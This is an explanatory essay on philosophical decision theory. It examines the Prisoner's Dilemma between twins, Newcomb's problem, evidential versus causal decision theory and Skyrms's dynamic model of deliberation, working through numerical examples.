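# Skyrms's model of deliberation and the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

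## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, and why do theories of choice disagree about it?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other does. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

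In the version between twins, each player also believes that the other thinks much as she does and will probably or certainly make the same choice. The twin need not be a relative. Philosophers have disagreed about the case since Robert Nozick described it in 1969. If a player's twin will do whatever she does, she seems to face a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. But her choice has no effect on her twin, and defecting gives her a better outcome whatever the twin does.

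Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher, modelled deliberation as a process in which a player's probabilities for her own acts change step by step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, a player who values acts by their effects ends up defecting. Judging whether this result counts for or against her requires understanding the two ways of valuing an act and why they rank the acts differently here.

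### From Newcomb's problem to the dilemma

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaced the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner can take a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner who leaves the box gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Taking the box is defecting. Lewis calls it "ratting", a name he chose because he considers the act rational. One prisoner's payoffs look like this, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped:

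| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The same table describes Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both.

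In both problems the player can have $1,000 for the taking, and in both she may also get a million, though nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. The problems differ only in what the million depends on. In Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand, and in the dilemma on the other prisoner's leaving his. Lewis closes the gap step by step:

- The prediction need not come before the choice. Putting the money in the box beforehand is a vivid way of making sure that the player cannot influence it, but only the lack of influence matters. A prediction at the same moment, or even afterwards, would pose the same problem.
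- Nobody need make a prediction. It is enough that some process has an outcome that *could* warrant one, and that the million depends on this outcome. A machine could fill the box without anyone forming a belief about the player.
- The process can be a simulation. One could build a replica of the player, put it in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica's choice is evidence about hers whether or not anybody uses it as evidence. An atom-for-atom duplicate would serve, and so would a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and the replica may be a poor one.
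- The replica can be another person in the same predicament. The other prisoner is the one nearest to hand.

When the other prisoner replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the player gets her million if and only if he leaves his thousand. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Lewis describes it as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

If the equivalence holds, it answers philosophers who had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anyone about rational choice, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are common. It also means that someone who would leave the thousand because a reliable predictor rewards those who leave it should cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis would take the thousand and defect. He held that defecting is rational however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are of choosing alike, because neither prisoner's choice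 affects whether the other rats on her.

### Two ways of valuing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act's value is the payoff one should expect on learning that one does it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act's value depends on what it would bring about, so the twin's choice is held fixed. On both views, an act's value is a weighted average of its payoffs over the twin's possible choices, but the probabilities used as weights differ.

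Write u(A, C) for the player's payoff if she does A and her twin cooperates, and u(A, D) for her payoff if she does A and her twin defects. The evidential expected utility of A, or V, is

V(A) = P(twin cooperates | A) × u(A, C) + P(twin defects | A) × u(A, D)

where the upright bar means "given that". The causal expected utility, or U, is

U(A) = P(twin cooperates) × u(A, C) + P(twin defects) × u(A, D)

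Skyrms calls V the Jeffrey expected utility and U the Savage expected utility, after Richard Jeffrey and Leonard Savage. Strictly, a causal decision theorist uses the probability that the twin *would* cooperate if the player did A. But when the two choices are causally independent, this equals the unconditional probability that the twin cooperates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

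Skyrms's own example has milder payoffs than the boxes of money. Its players are Max and Moritz, who share their names with the two boys in Wilhelm Busch's picture story of 1865. These are Max's payoffs:

| | Moritz cooperates | Moritz defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Max cooperates** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Max defects** | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose Max thinks that Moritz has a 0.9 chance of matching him, whichever act he chooses. Then

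V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

V(defect) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

and by EDT Max should cooperate. To work out U he needs his overall probability that Moritz cooperates. Say that it is one half:

U(cooperate) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

U(defect) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

By CDT he should defect, and by a wide margin.

The even odds are less arbitrary than they look. If Max is himself evenly torn, he should give Moritz a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 chance of cooperating. If he becomes 90% sure that he will cooperate, the chance that Moritz does so rises to 0.82, and both causal utilities rise with it, to about 0.74 for cooperating and 0.93 for defecting. So the correlation does enter into U, by way of Max's opinion about what he himself is going to do. What it cannot do is reverse the ranking. If q is the probability that Moritz cooperates, then

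U(defect) − U(cooperate) = 0.6 − 0.5q

which is 0.6 when Moritz is certain to defect, 0.1 when he is certain to cooperate, and positive everywhere between.

One act strictly dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state of the world. Here the states are Moritz's two choices, and defecting gains Max 0.1 more than cooperating in one state and 0.6 more in the other. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, so Max seems to need no probabilities to decide.

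Dominance arguments go wrong, though, when the act influences the state. Suppose a student decides not to study because, whether she passes or fails, she will have had a nicer week. Her premise may be true, but studying makes passing more likely, so she cannot treat the result as settled. Causal and evidential decision theorists both reject her reasoning, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Causal decision theorists object that studying *affects* the result. Since Max's choice has no effect on Moritz's, they consider Max's own dominance argument sound. Evidential decision theorists reject his argument too, because they object to dominance reasoning whenever the state is *probabilistically* dependent on the act, as Moritz's choice is on Max's. Both sides accept each other's calculations, so more calculation will not settle the disagreement.

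### How alike the twins must be

The two theories disagree only if the twins are similar enough. Let p be the probability that Moritz makes the same choice as Max, and assume p is the same whichever act Max chooses. Then V(cooperate) is 0.9p, and V(defect) is 0.6p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.4p. Cooperating has the higher V if and only if 1.3p > 1, which means p is above 10/13, or about 0.77. Below that threshold, Max should defect on either theory. In this example p is 0.9, so the theories disagree.

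The same derivation works for any payoffs. Call what a player gets for defecting alone T, for mutual cooperation R, for mutual defection P and for cooperating alone S. The theories disagree when

p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

With the boxes of money, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. Lewis writes it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, which is 0.001 if value is proportional to money. The conflict can therefore arise even if the twin matches the player only slightly more often than a coin would. This is why Lewis can allow such a poor replica and why he expects the conflict to be so common in real life.

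The threshold is much higher for some other payoffs. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a case in which the player gets $1,100 or nothing for taking one box and $2,100 or $1,000 for taking both. The threshold there is 0.9545. The conflict becomes harder to produce as the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection shrinks.

A twin might be better at matching one act than the other. Lewis deals with this by averaging the two reliabilities, which works for his payoffs because defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does. Max's gain from defecting varies with what Moritz does, so the average doesn't determine which act has the higher V. If Moritz matches cooperation with probability 0.9 and defection with probability 0.6, V is 0.81 for cooperating and 0.76 for defecting, which favors cooperating. If the two reliabilities are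 swapped, V is 0.54 for cooperating and 0.64 for defecting, which favors defecting, though the average is still 0.75. The figure of 10/13 therefore holds only when Moritz is equally good at matching either act.

### Objections to the equivalence

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. As Badici explains the argument, a player can be nearly sure that both prisoners will choose alike without taking her own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose Max is 99% sure that he will defect and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that Moritz will. He is then about 98% sure that they will choose alike. But if he learned that he was going to cooperate, he would still be 99% sure that Moritz would defect. V is 0.009 for cooperating and 0.604 for defecting, so the theories agree that he should defect.

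Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes anything. On this view, the other prisoner is a replica only if he reasons in a similar way, and a coincidence of choices is not enough. This seems right, and the original paper already supports it. The average of Max's two reliabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, is 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.5005. Lewis adds in a footnote that a case without conflict might still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, so part of the dispute is over how to use the name. Sobel later pointed out, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, that only some Newcomb problems are Prisoner's Dilemmas. None of this affects the case of twins, since Sobel counted psychological twins among the dilemmas that are Newcomb problems. Their shared way of thinking makes each one's choice evidence about the other's.

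José Luis Bermúdez goes further and holds that no Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. One of his arguments, from 2015, is that a prisoner faces another player, whereas someone facing Newcomb's predictor faces only a fixed feature of her surroundings. On his view, the predictor in effect knows what she will do, makes no real choice and has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici replies that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, could have predicted otherwise, and presumably prefers being right. The last point is a little strained, since the usual story gives the predictor no stake in anything. But the twin has whatever the predictor lacks as a player, since he makes a choice without knowing the player's and has payoffs of his own.

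Bermúdez's 2013 argument bears more directly on the twins. First, the equivalence holds only if each prisoner is highly confident that the other is a good replica. Second, a prisoner with that much confidence must regard the two outcomes in which they choose differently as "to all intents and purposes impossible", and someone who sees only two possible outcomes is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replied that the argument is unsound and the original equivalence correct. Badici attacks the first step. The equivalence requires only *some* potentially predictive process, however feeble, and with a threshold of 0.5005 neither prisoner needs to be highly confident that the other is a good replica.

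That is a good defence of the general thesis, but it helps little with the twins, because their case assumes that they are confident in each other. The theories conflict only if Max and Moritz are each more than 0.77 confident that the other will choose as he does. The second step therefore has to be addressed directly, but Badici only notes in passing that it is questionable.

Bermúdez's objection is not hard to answer when the probability of a match is 0.9. Max then gives a one in ten chance to the outcomes in which he and Moritz choose differently, so he treats them as possible. Bermúdez has more of a case if Max is certain that Moritz will match him, because the two mixed outcomes then have probability zero. But the usual definition of the game depends on how the players rank the four outcomes, not on how likely they think each one is. Even if this game shouldn't be called a Prisoner's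 Dilemma, the theories still disagree about it, because V is 0.9 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, while U is higher for defecting at every value of q.

His objection still leaves a doubt about CDT. Suppose Max is certain that he and Moritz will both cooperate. A causal decision theorist must tell him that he would do better to defect, since he would then get 1 instead of 0.9. Lewis accepted this consequence. An evidential decision theorist objects that Max is being told to pursue a payoff he already knows he won't get.

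## How does Skyrms's model of deliberation work, and why does it end in defection?

When Max works out that defecting looks better, he becomes more confident that he will defect, and so more confident that Moritz will too. His causal expected utilities depend partly on what he expects to do, so the ones he has just calculated are now out of date. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) modelled what happens when someone in this position keeps recalculating.

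### The cycle

A deliberator in the model begins in a state of indecision, which gives a probability to each act she might end up choosing. She then repeats four steps:

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability she gives to the act. The result is the value of the status quo, or what she should expect if she had to stop now and let her present inclinations decide.
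3. She shifts probability towards acts that beat the status quo.
4. She treats her new probabilities as information, revises her beliefs about whatever her payoffs depend on, and starts again.

A deliberational equilibrium is a state that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged. In that state, the deliberator may be certain of one act or still undecided between several.

She doesn't just do the best act after the first step. Skyrms's reason, as Pacuit (2012) explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, is that it would be incoherent to stop if she thinks further deliberation might change her decision and deliberating has no drawback.

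Pacuit's *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* gives an example of the difference this can make. Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French, but both would rather eat together than alone. Ann is 80% inclined to go to the French restaurant and Bob is 90% inclined to go to the Indian one, and each knows the other's inclination. If they act on their first calculation, Ann goes to the Indian restaurant and Bob goes to the French one, so they eat alone. If they adjust gradually and keep track of each other's adjustments, they both end up at the Indian restaurant.

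### Two rules for changing one's mind

Skyrms leaves open how far the probabilities move in the third step. He requires only that the rule for changing them "seek the good", which means that it may raise an act's probability only if the act beats the status quo, and must raise the total probability of all the acts that do. According to Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), Skyrms showed that if beliefs respond continuously to deliberation, an equilibrium for one such rule is an equilibrium for all of them. The choice of rule affects the speed and route of deliberation, and in a game with several equilibria it can also affect where the players end up.

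The book concentrates on two rules. The Darwin rule comes from evolutionary game theory, and it multiplies an act's probability by the ratio of the act's utility to that of the status quo:

p′(A) = p(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

An act worth 20% more than the status quo becomes 20% more probable. This rule requires that no utility be negative, and Max's payoffs already meet that condition.

The Nash rule adapts a construction that the mathematician John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It first works out each act's "covetability", which is the amount by which the act beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

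cov(A) = max(U(A) − U(status quo), 0)

p′(A) = (k × p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all the covetabilities)

The number k is an "index of caution". The higher it is, the more slowly the deliberator changes her mind.

Because the Darwin rule multiplies the current probabilities, it never changes a probability of 0 or 1, but the Nash rule can give a positive probability to an act that the deliberator had ruled out. For this reason, Skyrms thought that the Darwin rule fits better with ordinary probabilistic learning. He wrote that someone who is absolutely sure what he will do "needn't deliberate".

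### Following the other player's reasoning

In a game, a player's fourth step is to revise her opinion of the other player. Skyrms has her do this by *emulation*. She knows that the other player has just completed his own round of deliberation, so she goes through his calculation and adopts his new state of indecision as her probabilities for his acts.

She can do this only if she knows his starting probabilities and his rule. Skyrms also assumes that these are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. He proved that, given this assumption and rules that seek the good, the players are in deliberational equilibrium if and only if their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

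The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. By the theorem, then, twins who satisfy its assumptions can reach a deliberative equilibrium only at mutual defection. The theorem doesn't extend to every setting. In *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation*, Alexander (2010) found that players who interact only with their neighbours in a network can settle on states that aren't Nash equilibria of the underlying game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, such players would still end up defecting, because defecting has the higher causal utility against every neighbour.

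### Max and Moritz, round by round

The round-by-round calculations for Max and Moritz are new and combine the book's model with Lewis's case. Let p be the probability Max gives that he will cooperate, and q the probability he gives that Moritz will. Suppose each starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect, and both use the Darwin rule. Their calculations are then identical, so emulation keeps q equal to p throughout.

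The utilities for an evenly torn Max, 0.45 and 0.8, make the status quo worth 0.625. The new probability of cooperating is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.625 = 0.36. Both twins now recalculate with q = 0.36, and so on:

| Rounds completed | p | U(cooperate) | U(defect) | Expected payoff if they are certain to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
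| 2 | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.679 | 0.659 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.624 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.602 | 0.602 |

Max keeps moving toward defection because the advantage of defecting, 0.6 − 0.5q, is always positive. Under the Darwin rule, each round multiplies the odds of cooperating, p/(1 − p), by U(cooperate)/U(defect). That ratio is 0.9q/(0.6 + 0.4q), which reaches its maximum of 0.9 when q is 1. The odds therefore shrink by at least a tenth in every round, whatever Max believes about Moritz.

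The Nash rule also leads to defection, but more slowly. With k = 1, the probability of cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.426, 0.365, 0.317 and then 0.278, and after a hundred rounds it is still about 0.017.

The starting point also matters little. If both twins begin 99% sure that they will cooperate, the Darwin rule takes 28 rounds to bring p below a half, and four more to bring it below a thousandth. The one exception is when Max begins *certain* that he will cooperate. The Darwin rule leaves him certain, although defecting would be worth 1 to him and his status quo is worth only 0.9. The rule therefore doesn't seek the good at that point, and mutual cooperation still isn't a Nash equilibrium. The Nash rule would cut p from 1 to 0.909 in one round.

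The last column of the table is awkward for a causal decision theorist. If Max is certain that Moritz will match him, he should expect 0.9 with probability p and 0.6 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 0.6 + 0.3p. This is the evidential value of his status quo, and it falls from 0.75 towards 0.6. Each round shifts probability to the act that looks better but lowers the payoff Max should expect.

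This is consistent, because defecting always has a higher U than cooperating at any given value of q, but q falls as p falls, and both utilities fall with it. At the start, defecting looks to be worth 0.8, but Max never gets to act on that estimate. By the time he has almost decided to defect, he is nearly sure that Moritz will too, and defecting is worth about 0.6.

The status quo in the two rules doesn't reflect the loss in the same way. It starts at 0.625 rather than 0.75, because it averages the causal utilities as if the twins' choices were independent. Max learns from emulation how likely Moritz is to cooperate, but not how their choices are correlated. Unlike an evidential deliberator, a causal deliberator doesn't need to know the correlation.

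### Harper's objection to emulation

Is emulation a reasonable way to revise one's beliefs? Harper doubts that it fits the usual account of learning from uncertain evidence, which is Jeffrey's rule. Suppose something changes a person's confidence in A without making her certain of it. Her new probability for some other proposition B should then be

P′(B) = P(B | A) × P′(A) + P(B | not A) × P′(not A)

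The conditional probabilities stay the same, and only the weights on them change. The rule seems to suit a deliberator well because each round directly changes her probabilities for her own acts, so anything else she learns should follow from that change.

Harper tested this on a game in which one player either complies with a threat or defies it, and the other either carries the threat out or backs down. Complying gives the first player 0.5 and the second 1. Defying gives both players 0 if the second carries out the threat, and gives the first 1 and the second 0.5 if he backs down. Both start evenly torn and use the Darwin rule with emulation. Between the second and third rounds, the probability of defying rises from 0.545 to 0.624 and the probability of backing down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. Let x be the first player's probability that the other backs down given that she defies, and y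 the same given that she complies. If she were following Jeffrey's rule, both of these would hold:

0.692 = 0.455y + 0.545x

0.782 = 0.376y + 0.624x

The solution for x is about 1.2, but no probability can exceed 1, so emulation isn't Jeffrey's rule applied to one's own acts. Skyrms had suggested that such worries should ease if we treat deliberation as a "black box", whose outputs can be coherent even if nobody specifies the evidence behind them. Harper accepts that this approach may be available, but points out that it rules out the more detailed account that Jeffrey's rule would have given.

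The clash is less damaging than it first appears, because Harper's first player has no reason to treat her own inclination to defy as evidence about the second player, who is a quite different person in a different position. She learns about him by following his calculation. But Max's inclinations are evidence about Moritz because the twins resemble each other. If emulation and Jeffrey's rule gave conflicting answers in their case, it would be unclear what Max ought to believe.

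For a perfect twin they agree. The probability that Moritz cooperates is 1 given that Max does and 0 given that he doesn't, so Jeffrey's rule gives q = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, just as emulation does. If Moritz matches Max only nine times in ten, Jeffrey's rule gives

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Emulation still gives q = p if the twins start in the same state and use the same rule, so the two methods now agree only when p is 0.5. If Moritz goes through the same deliberation and still sometimes chooses differently, he must sometimes slip between deciding and acting, or something else must cause the mismatch. Jeffrey's rule allows for such mismatches through the figure of 0.9, while emulation leaves them out.

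The outcome is the same with either method. With q = 0.1 + 0.8p, the advantage of defecting is 0.55 − 0.4p, which is always at least 0.15. Under the Darwin rule, p then falls from 0.5 to 0.36, 0.206, 0.081 and 0.019. Max ends up certain that he will defect and 90% sure that Moritz will, and defecting is worth 0.64 to him.

The result also doesn't depend on keeping the conditional probabilities fixed. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that they should change as an agent learns about her own beliefs and desires. Such changes could greatly affect someone who deliberates by evidential value, but a causal deliberator in this game still ends up defecting, because her odds of cooperating shrink at every value of q.

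### Ratifiability

There is a way to test the destination without following the path. Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best on the supposition that she will do it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made the idea precise. An act A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B,

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

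where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent first updated her beliefs on the supposition that she will do A.

When the twin matches Max nine times in ten, q becomes 0.9 if Max supposes that he will cooperate. U is then 0.81 for cooperating and 0.96 for defecting, so cooperating fails the test. If he supposes that he will defect, q becomes 0.1, and U is 0.09 for cooperating and 0.64 for defecting, so defecting passes. The result is the same with a perfect twin: U is 0.9 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if Max supposes that he will cooperate, and 0 and 0.6 if he supposes that he will defect.

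Skyrms also proved a *ratifiability lemma*, which strengthens the case for the test. Suppose an agent knows that she will learn something, whether from an experiment or just by thinking, and will then update on it and choose an act that maximizes U. Suppose she also knows which act she would choose for each thing she might learn, including how she would break ties. Then she is certain from the outset that she will choose a ratifiable act.

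If she gives an act any chance, there must be something she might learn that would make it the best act. If there are several such things, the act maximizes U given each of them, so it also maximizes U given that one or another of them is true. When she learns that she will do the act, she learns only that one of these things is true. So the act maximizes U on the supposition that she does it, which is what it means for the act to be ratifiable.

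The lemma implies that if Max knows this much about himself, he must be certain before he starts deliberating that he will defect, because defecting is his only ratifiable act. Skyrms drew the same conclusion about Newcomb's problem, where such an agent is sure from the start that she will take both boxes. The evidential value of cooperating is then undefined for Max, because it depends on probabilities conditional on an act to which he gives probability 0. Skyrms adds that this depends on the agent being certain of her act. If her probability for the act she settles on is less than 1, a correlation can remain at the end of deliberation. He mentions that Bas van Fraassen had made this point with a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone.

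The lemma also implies that a Max who starts evenly torn can't know that he is going to maximize U. Yet emulation requires him to know the starting probabilities and the rule, and from these he could calculate where the process ends. The gradual fall from 0.5 to 0.006 makes sense only for what Skyrms calls a "myopic" deliberator, who considers one round at a time and doesn't think ahead to the moment of choice.

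Harper has a related complaint about the Darwin rule. In one version of his game, the second player's decision is settled after one round, but the first player's probability of making the obvious reply rises slowly, through 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and is still below 1 after eight rounds. Extra rounds are supposed to be worthwhile because they may bring relevant information, but here they bring none. Max does learn about Moritz from his rounds, but nothing that could change which act he prefers.

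### A problem in which deliberation matters

The model's value is easier to see in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978 than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one act dominates the other. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already names a city, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be, and he will die if and only if he is in that city. Whichever city he expects to be in, Death is probably going there too, so he would do better to choose the other.

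Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives a version in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. Let a be the probability that Aleppo is the city written in the book. Staying is worth 10a. Fleeing is worth 9(1 − a) − a, or 9 − 10a. Fleeing is better when a is below 0.45, and staying is better when a is above 0.45. As the man becomes more likely to choose one city, the other looks better, until he reaches the point where they tie. If the predictions are right 99% of the time, he reaches it when his probability of fleeing is about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474, but that is the value of a at which the acts would tie if dying in Aleppo were worth 0 instead of −1. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, puts the equilibrium at one half in the symmetric version, where fleeing subtracts nothing.

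Here the man's first calculation can mislead him, because the act it recommends depends on what he first expected himself to do. Neither act is ratifiable, so the assumptions of the ratifiability lemma can't all be true, as Skyrms shows with a similar problem about a mean demon. An agent who knew that she would maximize U, and knew how she would break ties, would have to be certain of choosing a ratifiable act.

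Armendt observes that deliberation about Newcomb's problem has no such twists. Growing confidence that one will take both boxes never makes taking only one look better, so a causal deliberator can move directly toward taking both. The same is true of Max. His two acts would tie only if 0.6 − 0.5q were zero, but then the probability q that Moritz cooperates would have to be 1.2, which is impossible.

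## Does the deliberator lose by ignoring the correlation?

If twins are certain to match, those who cooperate get 0.9 each, while those who deliberate as Skyrms describes get 0.6. If they match nine times in ten, the averages are 0.81 and 0.64. It is fair to ask why a causal deliberator's procedure is rational if it predictably leaves her with less.

### The argument from riches

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long put this question to people who take both. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that he never had a choice about the million. When he chose, the opaque box was already empty, so he could only take the thousand or leave it. He borrows Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

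Only half of this reply carries over to the twins. If Moritz defects, Max can't get 0.9 and can only choose between 0 and 0.6. But nobody is rewarding irrationality here, since Moritz defects because he deliberates just as Max does. Lewis can blame the two-boxer's poverty on an odd predictor, whereas two defecting twins do badly because both follow the same theory. This doesn't prove that either made a mistake, since neither could change what the other did, but they can't blame their result on a game set up to punish rational players.

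Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether a predictor could make evidential decision theorists poor in the same way, by leaving a million exactly when he expects the act with the lower V. He showed that this is impossible. Once the player believes the predictor's announcement, the act that earns the million has the higher V, so it is no longer the act that the predictor promised to reward. It is therefore consistent for evidential decision theorists to treat riches as a test of rationality and for causal decision theorists to refuse to. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* defends the same verdict against philosophers who think the argument refutes CDT.

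There is a standoff because Max's averages, 0.81 and 0.64, are just the V of cooperating and the V of defecting. Anyone who counts the difference against a causal deliberator is already assuming that V is the right measure of success.

*Riches and Rationality*, by Gallow, has a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, look for a measure that both sides accept. Chloe points out that Erica doesn't judge choices by riches alone either. When both boxes are transparent, a man who sees the million and still leaves the thousand ends up richer than Erica, who found her million missing, yet Erica agrees that he chose badly. Erica replies that he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Chloe then suggests comparing two acts over the same long run, so that both have the same opportunities.

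This comparison favors defecting for the twins, but it is another form of the ratifiability test, so an evidential decision theorist who rejects that test can reject the comparison too.

Chloe has to revise her proposal when a predictor hides $100 behind the one of two doors he expects her not to choose. He is right 80% of the time, so whichever door she chooses, the other would have done better on average. She then considers the long run that matches her deliberational equilibrium, where she is equally likely to choose either door, and calculates an average of $50. Erica corrects this to $20, because Chloe has treated her choice as independent of where the money is. Skyrms's status quo ignores the correlation between the twins in the same way.

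Chloe eventually decides that people's rationality shows in the wealth they create, not the wealth they end up with. This helps defend two-boxing, since a one-boxer does nothing to create her million, but it is a weaker defense of defecting against a twin. If Moritz cooperates, Max's cooperating lowers Max's own payoff by 0.1 but raises Moritz's by 0.9. Twins who cooperate therefore create each other's riches. A Max who cares only about his own payoff still has no reason to cooperate, but he can't dismiss those riches as money that was there before anyone chose.

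### Ensuring without causing

Lewis's reply assumes that Max has no control over what Moritz does. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, disagrees. He imagines walking up to what looks like a gigantic mirror, touching it and feeling flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he has met his double. He can't cause the double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that it does by throwing one himself. If he wants a bird dead on the other side, this is as good as causing its death. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation".

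Leslie then describes a Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer replica that matches the player's gestures so well that its screen could pass for a mirror. According to the dominance argument, the player should still defect, but Leslie thinks hardly anyone facing the screen would. He compares the replica to an actor who tries to imitate the player. The player's act does influence the actor's, so the dominance argument fails in that case, even if the actor fails to match the player 8% of the time. Leslie sees no reason why the argument should succeed against an equally reliable replica.

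Causal decision theorists do see a reason. The argument fails against the actor because defecting would change what the actor does. Leslie's guarantee depends on the claim that if Max cooperated, Moritz would too. We can reach that claim only by reasoning backwards from Max's act to the shared nature that must have produced it, and then forwards to Moritz's act. Lewis rejects such "back-tracking" conditionals as a guide to choice. If we hold the past fixed, Max's choice makes no difference to what Moritz does.

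Leslie doesn't accept every inference of this kind. Suppose certain genes cause a disease and also make people likely to smoke. He denies that someone who smokes thereby helps to ensure that her identical twin gets the disease. In his view, an act can ensure similar behavior in a double, but not the underlying factors that cause the behavior in both. This distinction lets him avoid some absurd advice, but it is hard to justify. Moritz's choice comes from whatever factors he and Max have in common. If Max's act can't ensure those factors, it is unclear how it can ensure the choice they cause.

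### Deliberating by evidential value

Suppose Max keeps Skyrms's cycle but uses V in place of U. If the conditional probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, V stays at 0.81 for cooperating and 0.64 for defecting, whatever he expects to do. Under the Darwin rule, his odds of cooperating then grow by about 27% each round. If he starts out 50% sure that he will cooperate, he is 91% sure after ten rounds and 99% sure after twenty.

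Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that the conditional probabilities shouldn't stay fixed, because a player who knows her own mind will find that the correlation disappears. Eells assumed that some common cause lies behind both the player's act and the state correlated with it. If she is rational, that cause can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, her act tells her nothing more about the cause, and so nothing more about the state. With T for the proposition that describes her beliefs and desires,

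P(state | act and T) = P(state | T)

The argument is known as the "tickle" defence, after a story in which the player feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Someone who has felt the tickle learns nothing more about the money from her choice. Knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires has the same effect, and Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle".

For the twins, the common cause is their shared way of thinking. If Max knows how he thinks, he already knows roughly how Moritz thinks, and his own act gives him no further evidence about Moritz's choice. V then equals U, and he should defect on either theory. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that a prisoner who has almost finished deliberating knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will after acting.

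Lewis conceded that the defence works for fully rational agents who know themselves, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that any theory makes demands real people can't meet, and that the two theories should be compared at their best. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the theories conflict in principle, but it is less helpful to Max if he doesn't know his own mind and has to decide anyway.

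Another difficulty is that Eells and Jeffrey didn't explain how deliberation produces the self-knowledge they relied on. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) outlines one version of Eells's argument, in which the agent works out V, inclines tentatively towards an act, and then works out V again in light of that inclination. Skyrms modelled such a process in 1982. He assumed that the two conditional probabilities approach each other as the agent becomes nearly certain of either act, and stay well apart while she is undecided.

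Huttegger explains that this can make an agent facing Newcomb's problem stop short of a decision. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. As she grows more certain, the correlation weakens and taking two boxes starts to look better, so she moves back. She settles where the two acts look equally good, almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she starts out inclined enough towards taking two boxes, she ends up taking both.

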